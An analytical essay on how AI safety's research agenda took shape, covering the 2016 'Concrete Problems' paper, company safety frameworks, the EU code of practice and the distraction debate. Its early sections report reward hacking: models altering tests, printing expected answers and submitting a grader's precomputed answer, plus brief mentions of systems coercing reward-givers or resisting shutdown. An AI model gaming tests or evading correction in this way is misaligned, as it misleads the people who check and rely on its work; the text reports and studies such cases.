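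Researchers could not run experiments on Bostrom's machine, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described dangers they could study in existing systems. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked at Google Brain and later co-founded Anthropic; their co-authors came from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper sorted accidents into five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

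| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that the designer did not intend | Closes its eyes so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want is too expensive to do often | Throws out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
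| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things, some of them dangerous | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Cleans a factory as if it were an office |

Suppose the robot loses one point for every mess it can see at the end of each minute. The office has ten messes, and the robot can clean one a minute. If it cleans, it loses nine points after the first minute, eight after the second and so on, or 45 in all. If it closes its eyes instead, it loses none. A system that learns to maximise this reward will close its eyes, and a better learner will discover this sooner.

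Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures have general causes and are not just mistakes by careless designers. Sensors give a system only a partial view of the world. A measure that normally tracks success can stop tracking it once a system pursues the measure. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain. A reward also has to be computed somewhere, such as in a sensor that the system could tamper with. If a person supplies the reward, the system has a reason to coerce that person.

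Tests followed quickly. In December 2016 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Jack Clark described a program meant to win a boat race. It scored more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while its boat caught fire. The next year DeepMind researchers published small grid-based games that tested for reward hacking and several of the other problems.

Language models then made the problem practical. Companies train models to write software by rewarding programs that pass automated tests. A model can pass by solving the problem or by recognising the test and printing the expected answer. Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model sometimes printed expected answers and sometimes altered the tests. The May system card for Anthropic's next models gave reward hacking its own section. METR found the same year that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about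 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one attempt, o3 found the answer the grading program had already calculated and submitted it.

Amodei and colleagues also suggested leaving a plausible loophole open and checking whether a system uses it. Testers now do something similar when they give a model an impossible programming task and count how often it cheats instead of admitting failure.

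Reward hacking's place in company policy is less clear. None of the three policies compared below names it as a category of risk, but it falls under the broader heading of misalignment and under rules about training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning because it trains models by reward. By then, OpenAI's agents had tried to hack the program grading them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing among the company's safeguards for using models internally.

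### What the 2016 paper kept and dropped

The paper kept the central claim of the older argument, that a system can do harm by pursuing its goal well. It states that a badly chosen objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", so making the system more skilled would not solve the problem.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set superintelligence aside. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents, and that doing so could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Amodei made a similar complaint about science fiction in 2026. The change made AI accidents a respectable topic among machine learning researchers, who could now publish experiments on them. But a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing messes is only a nuisance. To conclude that AI could cause human extinction, one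 also has to argue that a far more capable system would hide what it was doing, gain power and resist correction. A company could therefore stop its models from cheating on programming tests without answering Bostrom's argument about superintelligence.

In fairness, the 2016 paper predicted that these problems would become more serious as systems gained autonomy, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests it was right. The paper also briefly discussed how to keep an agent from blocking attempts to shut it down.

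The paper left out other critics' concerns too. It defined an accident as a case where designers had a certain objective in mind and the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". If an employer buys software to watch its workers every minute of the day and the software does so, the workers may suffer, but there has been no accident because nothing unexpected has happened. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and economics, but described accidents as another class of problem. They did write that designers really want to avoid harming other people's interests, and they suggested that the machine should learn what those interests are, but this would not in itself give the people affected a say.

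*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five 2016 definitions to real cases and looked for what the definitions missed. It concluded that the vocabulary covers many real failures, but that understanding them also requires looking at the people and organisations around a system. The 2016 list was meant to get experiments started, so it is not surprising that it was incomplete.

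### Grants, courses and prizes

This kind of work was funded before the paper appeared. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute divided about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, among 37 projects, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on giving machines the right goals. Later, AGI Safety Fundamentals, a free online course that many newcomers took in the early 2020s, included a unit on misspecified rewards.

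In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace the AI safety community's epistemic culture, meaning the habits and institutions by which it decides what it knows, to three ideas: effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), existential risk, and AI safety itself. They then examine four ways members develop and spread these ideas: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

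A newcomer might read career advice that ranks AI risk among the world's most important problems, discuss it on a forum, take a course, enter a competition and then win a grant or a job. Each stage rewards people who already accept the field's choice of problems. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, offered prizes of up to $50,000 for ideas about a puzzle in which an AI guards a diamond and a thief covers the security camera with a picture of it. Entrants had to find a way to get the AI to tell people what it knows, even though the camera still shows a diamond. The puzzle is a more sophisticated version of the robot that closes its eyes. Entrants didn't need a doctorate or a university post, but they had to work on the question they were given.

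According to a summary of Ahmed's argument by Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where she worked with most of her co-authors, members of this community have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their views in the debate. Their culture also combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge, according to the summary, which was written for a talk she gave. This could explain how a company comes to favour some problems without anyone deciding to exclude the rest, since it hires people who learned the same list of problems.

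Ahmed and her colleagues studied one community in depth and did not examine parallel ones in the same way. AI ethics also has grants, conferences and moral convictions, so their study can't show that AI safety's culture is unusually closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points to one real difference: researchers worried about existential risk built much of their intellectual world outside universities. This let them avoid some of academia's problems, but they may also have lost some of its strengths.

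Grants seem to steer research less than one might expect. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a data analysis published on the forum LessWrong, found that funding and scientific attention rarely coincide. Research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, received about 37 times the attention expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. In AI governance, funding outpaced publications. The analysis also found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. The interpretability figure is less surprising given that AI companies can make a subject prominent by hiring for it, and they employ interpretability teams, whose salaries would not appear as grants.

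### The risks in company policies

In 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A category in one company's document can therefore end up binding its competitors.

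The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for existing and novel weapons | Tracked | Critical level, with a lower warning level |
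| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research only | Grouped with biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Tracked | Critical level |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Two critical levels |
| Misaligned models | Threshold | Research only | Warning level for stealth and awareness of its situation |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Removed | Critical level, marked exploratory |

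All three lists include biological weapons and automated AI research, but they differ on almost everything else. Anthropic has a threshold for misalignment, the subject of the 2016 paper, while OpenAI only includes it among its research categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, points out that cybersecurity was the only tracked category that triggered safeguards against a misaligned model. None of the lists includes discrimination, privacy or loss of work. The companies say they address these elsewhere; Anthropic, for example, cites its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

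Listing a danger can place heavy demands on a company. OpenAI's framework requires it to stop developing a model with "critical" hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a model called Astra had come close to that level. OpenAI was revising the framework, and its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A danger without a threshold triggers no comparable response.

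### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, tracked four dangers, including persuasion. In 2024 the company rated its GPT-4o model "medium" for persuasion and "low" for the other three. On 15 April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the framework.

OpenAI now required a tracked danger to meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, severe, newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and tests must be able to measure the capability that could cause it. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. It said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the dangers of persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole. It would rely instead on its ban on using its products for political campaigning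 or lobbying, investigations of influence operations, and support for laws about labelling AI-generated content. It also promised to keep studying how models affect emotional well-being.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the update. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children or to people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their models approached it.

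An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who lacked his employer's permission to speak publicly, defended the change. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than helping someone make a weapon. He has a point, because persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. Radsch's remark about context also partly supports him, since a laboratory test cannot easily reproduce the circumstances of a lonely child or a censored country. But he emphasized the difficulty of testing more than OpenAI did, and OpenAI had already been testing for persuasion and publishing the results.

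In the same document, OpenAI created research categories for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but did not yet meet the five criteria. It made nuclear weapons one of them but left persuasion out, which implies that it doubted persuasion could cause harm on that scale. OpenAI also had a self-interested reason to remove persuasion. Goldman and Kahn note that it had previously promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk. A "high" score for persuasion would have blocked a release. But the same update relaxed that promise for all categories, so OpenAI did not need to remove persuasion to escape it.

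Google moved in the opposite direction five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that Google added "harmful manipulation" to its framework and developed new tests, some with human participants. Google still calls this category exploratory. It recommends the same level of security for a model capable of harmful manipulation as for one that helps with biological weapons, and argues against anything stricter because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

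Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, the same four that the EU's code of practice specifies. OpenAI sets tiers of increasing danger for the other three but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The critics of 2025 thus saw manipulation named again, because of European regulators, but without a threshold. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

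### A wider definition of AI safety

The dispute over persuasion is partly about what counts as safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, privacy, misinformation, the use of artists' work without consent and the concentration of power would qualify. So would checking whether a company harmed the workers who prepared its data.

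Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice tend to associate safety with future catastrophes or with the methods of safety engineering. They are proposing the meaning they think would serve best, not describing how the term is already used. They favor a wide definition because it would lead people to judge each project by the harm it could prevent. They conclude that safety research includes work on social harms as well as catastrophic ones, and that the two groups of researchers should work together more closely and both take part in political discussions of AI safety.

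The boundaries of a field affect whom its members read and whom politicians treat as experts. Legislators holding a hearing on AI safety, for example, are more likely to invite a scholar of discrimination if the field is defined widely.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the 2016 paper as evidence that something like their definition is common. That is a generous reading, because the paper was about unintended behaviour, and an employer who monitors his workers does so on purpose. A field defined that broadly would still have to set priorities, and its members might share few methods. An expert on viruses and an expert on employment law would struggle to review each other's work. A new definition would not change a company's thresholds either. OpenAI could agree that discrimination is a safety problem and still track only dangers that might kill thousands.

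### Measurement, earlier importance and company choice

Perhaps companies have little influence over which problems become standard, and researchers simply take up whatever they can measure. The best evidence for this is adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a program mistakes them for something else. Researchers described them in 2013, the errors were easy to count, and the subject became a standard part of AI safety years before companies had frontier safety frameworks. Reward hacking is also easy to count, but it is weaker evidence because customers don't want software that only pretends to work. Companies would have had to deal with it even if no critic had mentioned superintelligence.

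What companies can measure also affects what they put in their policies. OpenAI thought nuclear risks could be very severe but moved them to its research categories, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information.

Ease of measurement only partly explains which dangers the three frameworks track. None of them tracks discrimination, although researchers can measure differences in error rates between groups of people fairly precisely, as Timnit Gebru did in her 2018 study of face-analysis software. The companies also include dangers that they admit they can't measure well. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its threshold for AI research was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like", but it still kept a threshold for AI research.

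A long history of public concern is not enough to get a problem into a framework. Biological weapons are the best evidence that problems get in because they were already considered important. Governments had banned them by treaty half a century before the frameworks were written, and no company had to be persuaded that they were dangerous. But many countries had also outlawed discrimination long before chatbots existed, and the frameworks left it out.

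Persuasion is the clearest case of company choice. Propaganda was an old concern and OpenAI had a way to test for it, so if either history or measurement had determined the list of problems, persuasion would have stayed on it. OpenAI's managers removed it anyway. The case does not show that self-interest decided the matter, because Google sells similar products and made the opposite choice. An interest shared by all AI companies cannot explain both decisions.

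The definition of severe harm probably has more effect than any single decision of this kind. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get enough attention, which is reasonable in a document about catastrophes. But if a hiring system wrongly rejected 1% of ten million applicants, and each lost $10,000 in wages, the total loss would be $1 billion. Researchers could measure that loss, but however good their evidence, it would be less than a hundredth of what OpenAI's framework requires.

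## Which harms receive less research and weaker rules

OpenAI had to explain why it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, because critics could compare the new version with the old one. Discrimination had never been on the framework's list, so OpenAI never had to explain leaving it out. Political scientists call it a "non-decision" when an issue stays off an agenda without anyone openly refusing to consider it.

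### Non-decisions

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who measured power by recording who won political disputes, arguing that this method overlooks anyone powerful enough to keep a dispute from starting. They imagined a professor who decides to attack an old university policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent. He may fear seeming disloyal or expect to lose, and in either case the minutes will record no disagreement.

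Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compares Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana that both had filthy air. East Chicago passed a pollution law in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. East Chicago had several large employers, while Gary depended on U.S. Steel, which had founded the town. The company did little to oppose a law openly. Crenson concluded that its reputation for power discouraged people in Gary from raising the subject.

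A non-decision leaves no vote or letter to examine, so it is hard to say who caused it. The residents of Gary may have cared more about jobs than clean air. Every town also ignores many subjects, mostly for innocent reasons. Crenson compared Gary with a similar town that did act, which suggested that Gary could have acted too. Researchers can make similar comparisons for AI, for example between what companies and universities study, or between successive drafts of the same rules.

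### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities known for AI research. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Using keywords and a language model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half a paper.

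Companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, and paid less attention to problems such as bias. Strauss and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that only academics now study ethics and bias, because their chart of paper counts omits categories with fewer than ten papers.

They also searched the whole collection for words related to eight sensitive subjects. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The rates below are their counts divided by each group's total number of papers.

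| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive design | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
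| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, but about misinformation only a third as often. Commercial interest could explain this, since a chatbot that invents facts annoys paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people. The gap in medicine has an explanation unrelated to commercial interest, since three of the six universities run medical schools.

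On persuasion and copyright, however, universities did hardly any better than companies. Nearly 30 copyright lawsuits against AI developers were under way, but all eleven institutions together produced only about five papers on copyright. Companies' reluctance to study their own liabilities can't explain why academics neglected these topics too.

Strauss and colleagues think a lack of access to data is part of the explanation. Only the companies can see how millions of people use their chatbots, and they have little reason to share records that might help someone sue them. If this is right, a company can limit what universities study without persuading anyone that a subject is unimportant. But the counts cannot separate this explanation from the paper's other two, commercial incentives and the influence of people worried about extinction.

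The keyword search was also crude. For the row on persuasion, it matched words such as "addictive", "persuasive" and "reward-hacking", so it would count a paper about models that cheat on programming tests but might miss a study of lonely people's attachment to chatbots. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, where OpenAI had reported its tests for persuasion. Companies also do research they never publish. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was keeping results from competitors.

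Even so, companies' papers have a large influence on other researchers. The five companies produced 30% of the papers in the comparison but received 60% of the citations. They also devoted a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did, 16% against 12%, but concentrated on particular parts of the subject.

Academic conferences have published about as much research on ethics as on safety. In the collection that Roytburg and Miller used to map collaboration, 2,959 papers matched only their ethics keywords, 2,874 matched only their safety keywords and 609 matched both. Their choice of conferences contributed to this balance. Two of the three specialist conferences they included focus on ethics and fairness and published 1,473 papers, while the third, which covers security and trustworthiness, published 130. Roytburg and Miller also left out companies'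 technical reports. Still, nearly 3,000 papers are enough to show that academics have not neglected ethics.

Those papers may have trouble reaching people who work on alignment. Roytburg and Miller traced chains of co-authors between researchers. Within five steps, they could connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random. This indicates a moderate separation between the two groups.

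They put more emphasis on another result, that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups. With authors assigned to the two groups at random, the figure was still 52.9%. So most of this concentration arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, and it would exist even if the two fields mixed freely.

### How companies write about safety

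Companies' public documents also show which harms they emphasise. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company. Most of the 75 documents were blog-style updates and opinion pieces. The researchers coded each document's claims about safety and how they were presented.

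All three companies described safety as a duty they share with others. Google warned users against trusting AI's answers too much, Anthropic invited researchers and policy experts to help, and OpenAI wanted governments and developers to work together. The documents were much vaguer about accountability, which De and colleagues define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened, and they left it unclear who would have that obligation.

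Google recommended "a cautious approach" to liability and opposed changing the law until thorough research had shown that existing contract and tort law had failed. Under that approach, an injured person can still sue but has to show which of several parties caused the injury, which becomes harder as more parties share responsibility.

De and colleagues' sample is not ideal for studying accountability, because companies seldom accept liability in blog posts. Their contracts and court filings would reveal more. The study also doesn't compare AI companies with other industries. An airline's website may be equally vague about who pays after a crash, but treaties settle much of what airlines owe their passengers.

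One of the Google documents cites the Asilomar conference as an example of managing a risky technology through cooperation. But the Asilomar programme left out weapons and human genetic engineering. A company that follows that example could handle its chosen risks well without ever discussing the others.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. The 2024 articles used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. The article with the most mentions of ethics announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI labelled "Ethics & Safety", only seven used "ethics" in the text.

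OpenAI used the word somewhat more when writing for academic readers. The word or a variant of it appeared in 17.2% of the 180 research publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote, and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors. This suggests that OpenAI's vocabulary depends partly on its audience and collaborators, as Tyndall's did.

Word counts are a poor measure of concern, though. An article about protecting children can use the word "safety" throughout and never mention "ethics", even though it is about a present harm. Counts can also mislead when a word has a technical meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly because researchers use it for the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions.

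Wilfley and colleagues report significant "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to protect a company's reputation, but the term fits OpenAI poorly because the company hardly ever used the word "ethics". Their figures better support a narrower conclusion, that OpenAI discussed harm in the language of safety and risk. Someone with a complaint about justice would have had to restate it in those terms to fit that discussion.

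### The European Union's code of practice

Disputes over what counts as a safety risk can also affect the law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice gives the details, and companies that sign it have a recognised way to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts began drafting the code in autumn 2024, and its treatment of discrimination changed as they worked.

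| Version | Risks that companies must always assess | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Compulsory |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A main list, plus a weaker list of "additional risks for consideration" | Compulsory if large-scale and illegal, but most other fundamental rights optional |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional |
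| Final code, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider fundamental rights when looking for further risks, but judge for themselves which risks are systemic |

The four compulsory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*, the third draft's optional list also included risks to the environment, financial stability and democratic processes. A company had to examine an optional risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

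That condition comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, and on a narrow reading it excludes harms that weaker models could also cause. Suppose a chatbot that screens job applications recommends too few women for engineering posts. A much weaker model might have done the same, so on this reading the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, even if the new model screens a thousand times as many people. OpenAI's requirement that a tracked danger be newly possible also excludes old harms.

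Critics argued that the drafters had misread the law. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act told the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention", and called it dangerous and undemocratic.

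The negotiators are a good source on what Parliament wanted, but national governments also had to agree to the Act, and its definition refers to capabilities. The text gives some support to both readings, so the drafters had a choice, and it matters who could influence them.

#### Who had access to the drafters

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, describes the process using interviews and confidential lobbying papers. Nearly 400 organisations received approval to take part. Companies that develop large models were also invited to separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting. The other 350 or so could not attend, and insiders said those organisations never received the minutes.

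Civil society groups took part mainly in large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves. They had to submit questions in advance through an app where other participants voted on them. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said they could react to other speakers only with emojis. The groups had long asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft, when, she said, officials told them to expect minor changes at most.

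Google, by contrast, complained in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true in terms of the number of organisations. There is also a practical case for meeting developers separately, since they know their models best and would have to follow the code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society.

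The consultants who helped run the process had business connections with some of the companies. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups planned to complain to the EU's ombudsman. A professor of public management whom Corporate Europe Observatory consulted said such connections were neither illegal nor automatically a conflict of interest.

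#### What the two sides asked for

Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The change appeared in the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the two companies coordinated their lobbying, though both could have copied the wording from a trade association.

This is better evidence of company influence than a missing research paper, because a written request preceded the change. It does not prove that the request caused the change, because the drafters could have reached the same reading of the Act themselves. The companies' priorities also did not determine the whole list. Manipulation stayed compulsory in the third draft, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework a month later.

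Civil society groups wanted protection for fundamental rights to be compulsory. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) also warned that a company might refuse to give its business customers information about optional risks it had not selected. In the hiring example, the firm that builds the screening software might then have to discover the bias in a model it did not train. CDT's copy of the letter (2025) adds that outside assessors would be limited to the risks the developer had identified.

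The final code partly met these objections by telling companies to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, believed provisions on fundamental rights had been secured. Members of Parliament complained of last-minute removals and weaker risk assessment. The Commission and a board of national representatives approved the code in August 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among those that signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Meta refused to sign.

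European law also addresses discrimination by AI outside the code, through the AI Act's separate rules for systems used in hiring and lending and through ordinary equality law. But these rules fall mainly on the businesses that build and use such systems. The code is weaker on discrimination at an earlier stage, when the developer of the underlying model decides what to test.

#### Copyright

Copyright shows that a present harm can get detailed rules. Strauss and colleagues counted fewer papers on it than on any other subject, but one of the code's three chapters covers it. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, lists five measures in that chapter, including one that requires companies to comply when website owners refuse to let them collect material.

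Companies fought the copyright rules hard. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Companies also won concessions. An early draft would have prohibited uses of a model that infringe copyright, while the third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. Writers still had no list of the works that companies had trained on, and they said they could not file complaints without one.

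Copyright holders had two advantages over people worried about discrimination. The AI Act itself requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy, so the drafters could not make the subject optional. Publishers and authors also have organisations that defend their rights, and many had already gone to court. The number of research papers on a harm therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much it will be regulated.

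### The distraction hypothesis

According to the distraction argument, which Sarah Shoker repeated in September 2026, talk of extinction leads people to neglect present harms. Müller and Spielkamp make this argument on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated systems, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They object to multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of lives at stake, including those of future generations. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, a 1% chance of it counts as ten billion deaths. That is more than the number of people alive today, so no finding about discrimination in hiring could outweigh it.

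Müller and Spielkamp say this reasoning draws money as well as attention, and cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety. They add that the reasoning suits companies, because distant catastrophes do not threaten today's profits. That claim has become harder to defend since OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026. The $336 million shows that one funder cared a lot about safety, but not that it would otherwise have spent the money on discrimination.

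*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) takes the hypothesis that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms and breaks it into steps that each need evidence. In one version, the talk makes AI seem powerful, which attracts investment, and the investment leads to the distraction. But ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did attract investment, the hypothesis would still need evidence that the investment reduced work on present harms.

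#### The experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether news about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people recruited online. All three included people in the United States, and the second also included people in Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

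One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be.

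In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their belief that it could cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The third experiment confirmed the first effect but gave only weak support for the second. Across all groups in that experiment, people thought immediate harm was more likely than catastrophe and that AI was more capable of causing it.

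The second experiment gave weak evidence that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. People who had read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Testing many hypotheses makes chance findings more likely, and after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). In the larger third experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. Judging by its P value, the true effect probably lay between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as large as the second experiment's is unlikely.

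This is good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction doesn't make people stop worrying about bias or job losses, but it doesn't show what years of such coverage would do. Participants also didn't have to prioritize, since they could give every danger the highest score.

#### Budgets and legal drafting

Research managers have to divide a limited staff among subjects. If a company assigns 15 of its 20 safety researchers to alignment, five remain for everything else, even if all 20 care deeply about discrimination. But alarm about extinction could also persuade the company to hire ten more people, and then research on both alignment and discrimination might grow. Which happens depends on who controls the budget and why they are spending the money, and a survey of the public cannot measure that.

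A fall in one harm's share of research is weak evidence that other topics have crowded it out. Suppose a company publishes 10 papers on bias and 10 on alignment one year, then 10 on bias and 90 on alignment a few years later. The share on bias has dropped from 50% to 10%, but the number of bias papers hasn't changed. To show that alignment displaced bias, a researcher would need evidence that people or money had moved from bias research to alignment research, or that new money would otherwise have gone to bias.

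Outside the companies, there is some evidence that attention to extinction risk does not simply take money away from work on present harms. In November 2023, about six months after leading AI scientists and executives warned of extinction, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work focused on AI's present harms. It is unclear what they would have given without the warning, but talk of extinction does not seem to have used up the available money.

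Some writers nevertheless interpret Hoes and Gilardi's results broadly. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more careful, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

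The European code supports that caution, because public concern evidently did not decide which risks companies had to address. Hoes and Gilardi's American and British participants were more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, and Europeans may well have felt the same. Yet within a year the drafters had required companies to address loss of control but left discrimination optional.

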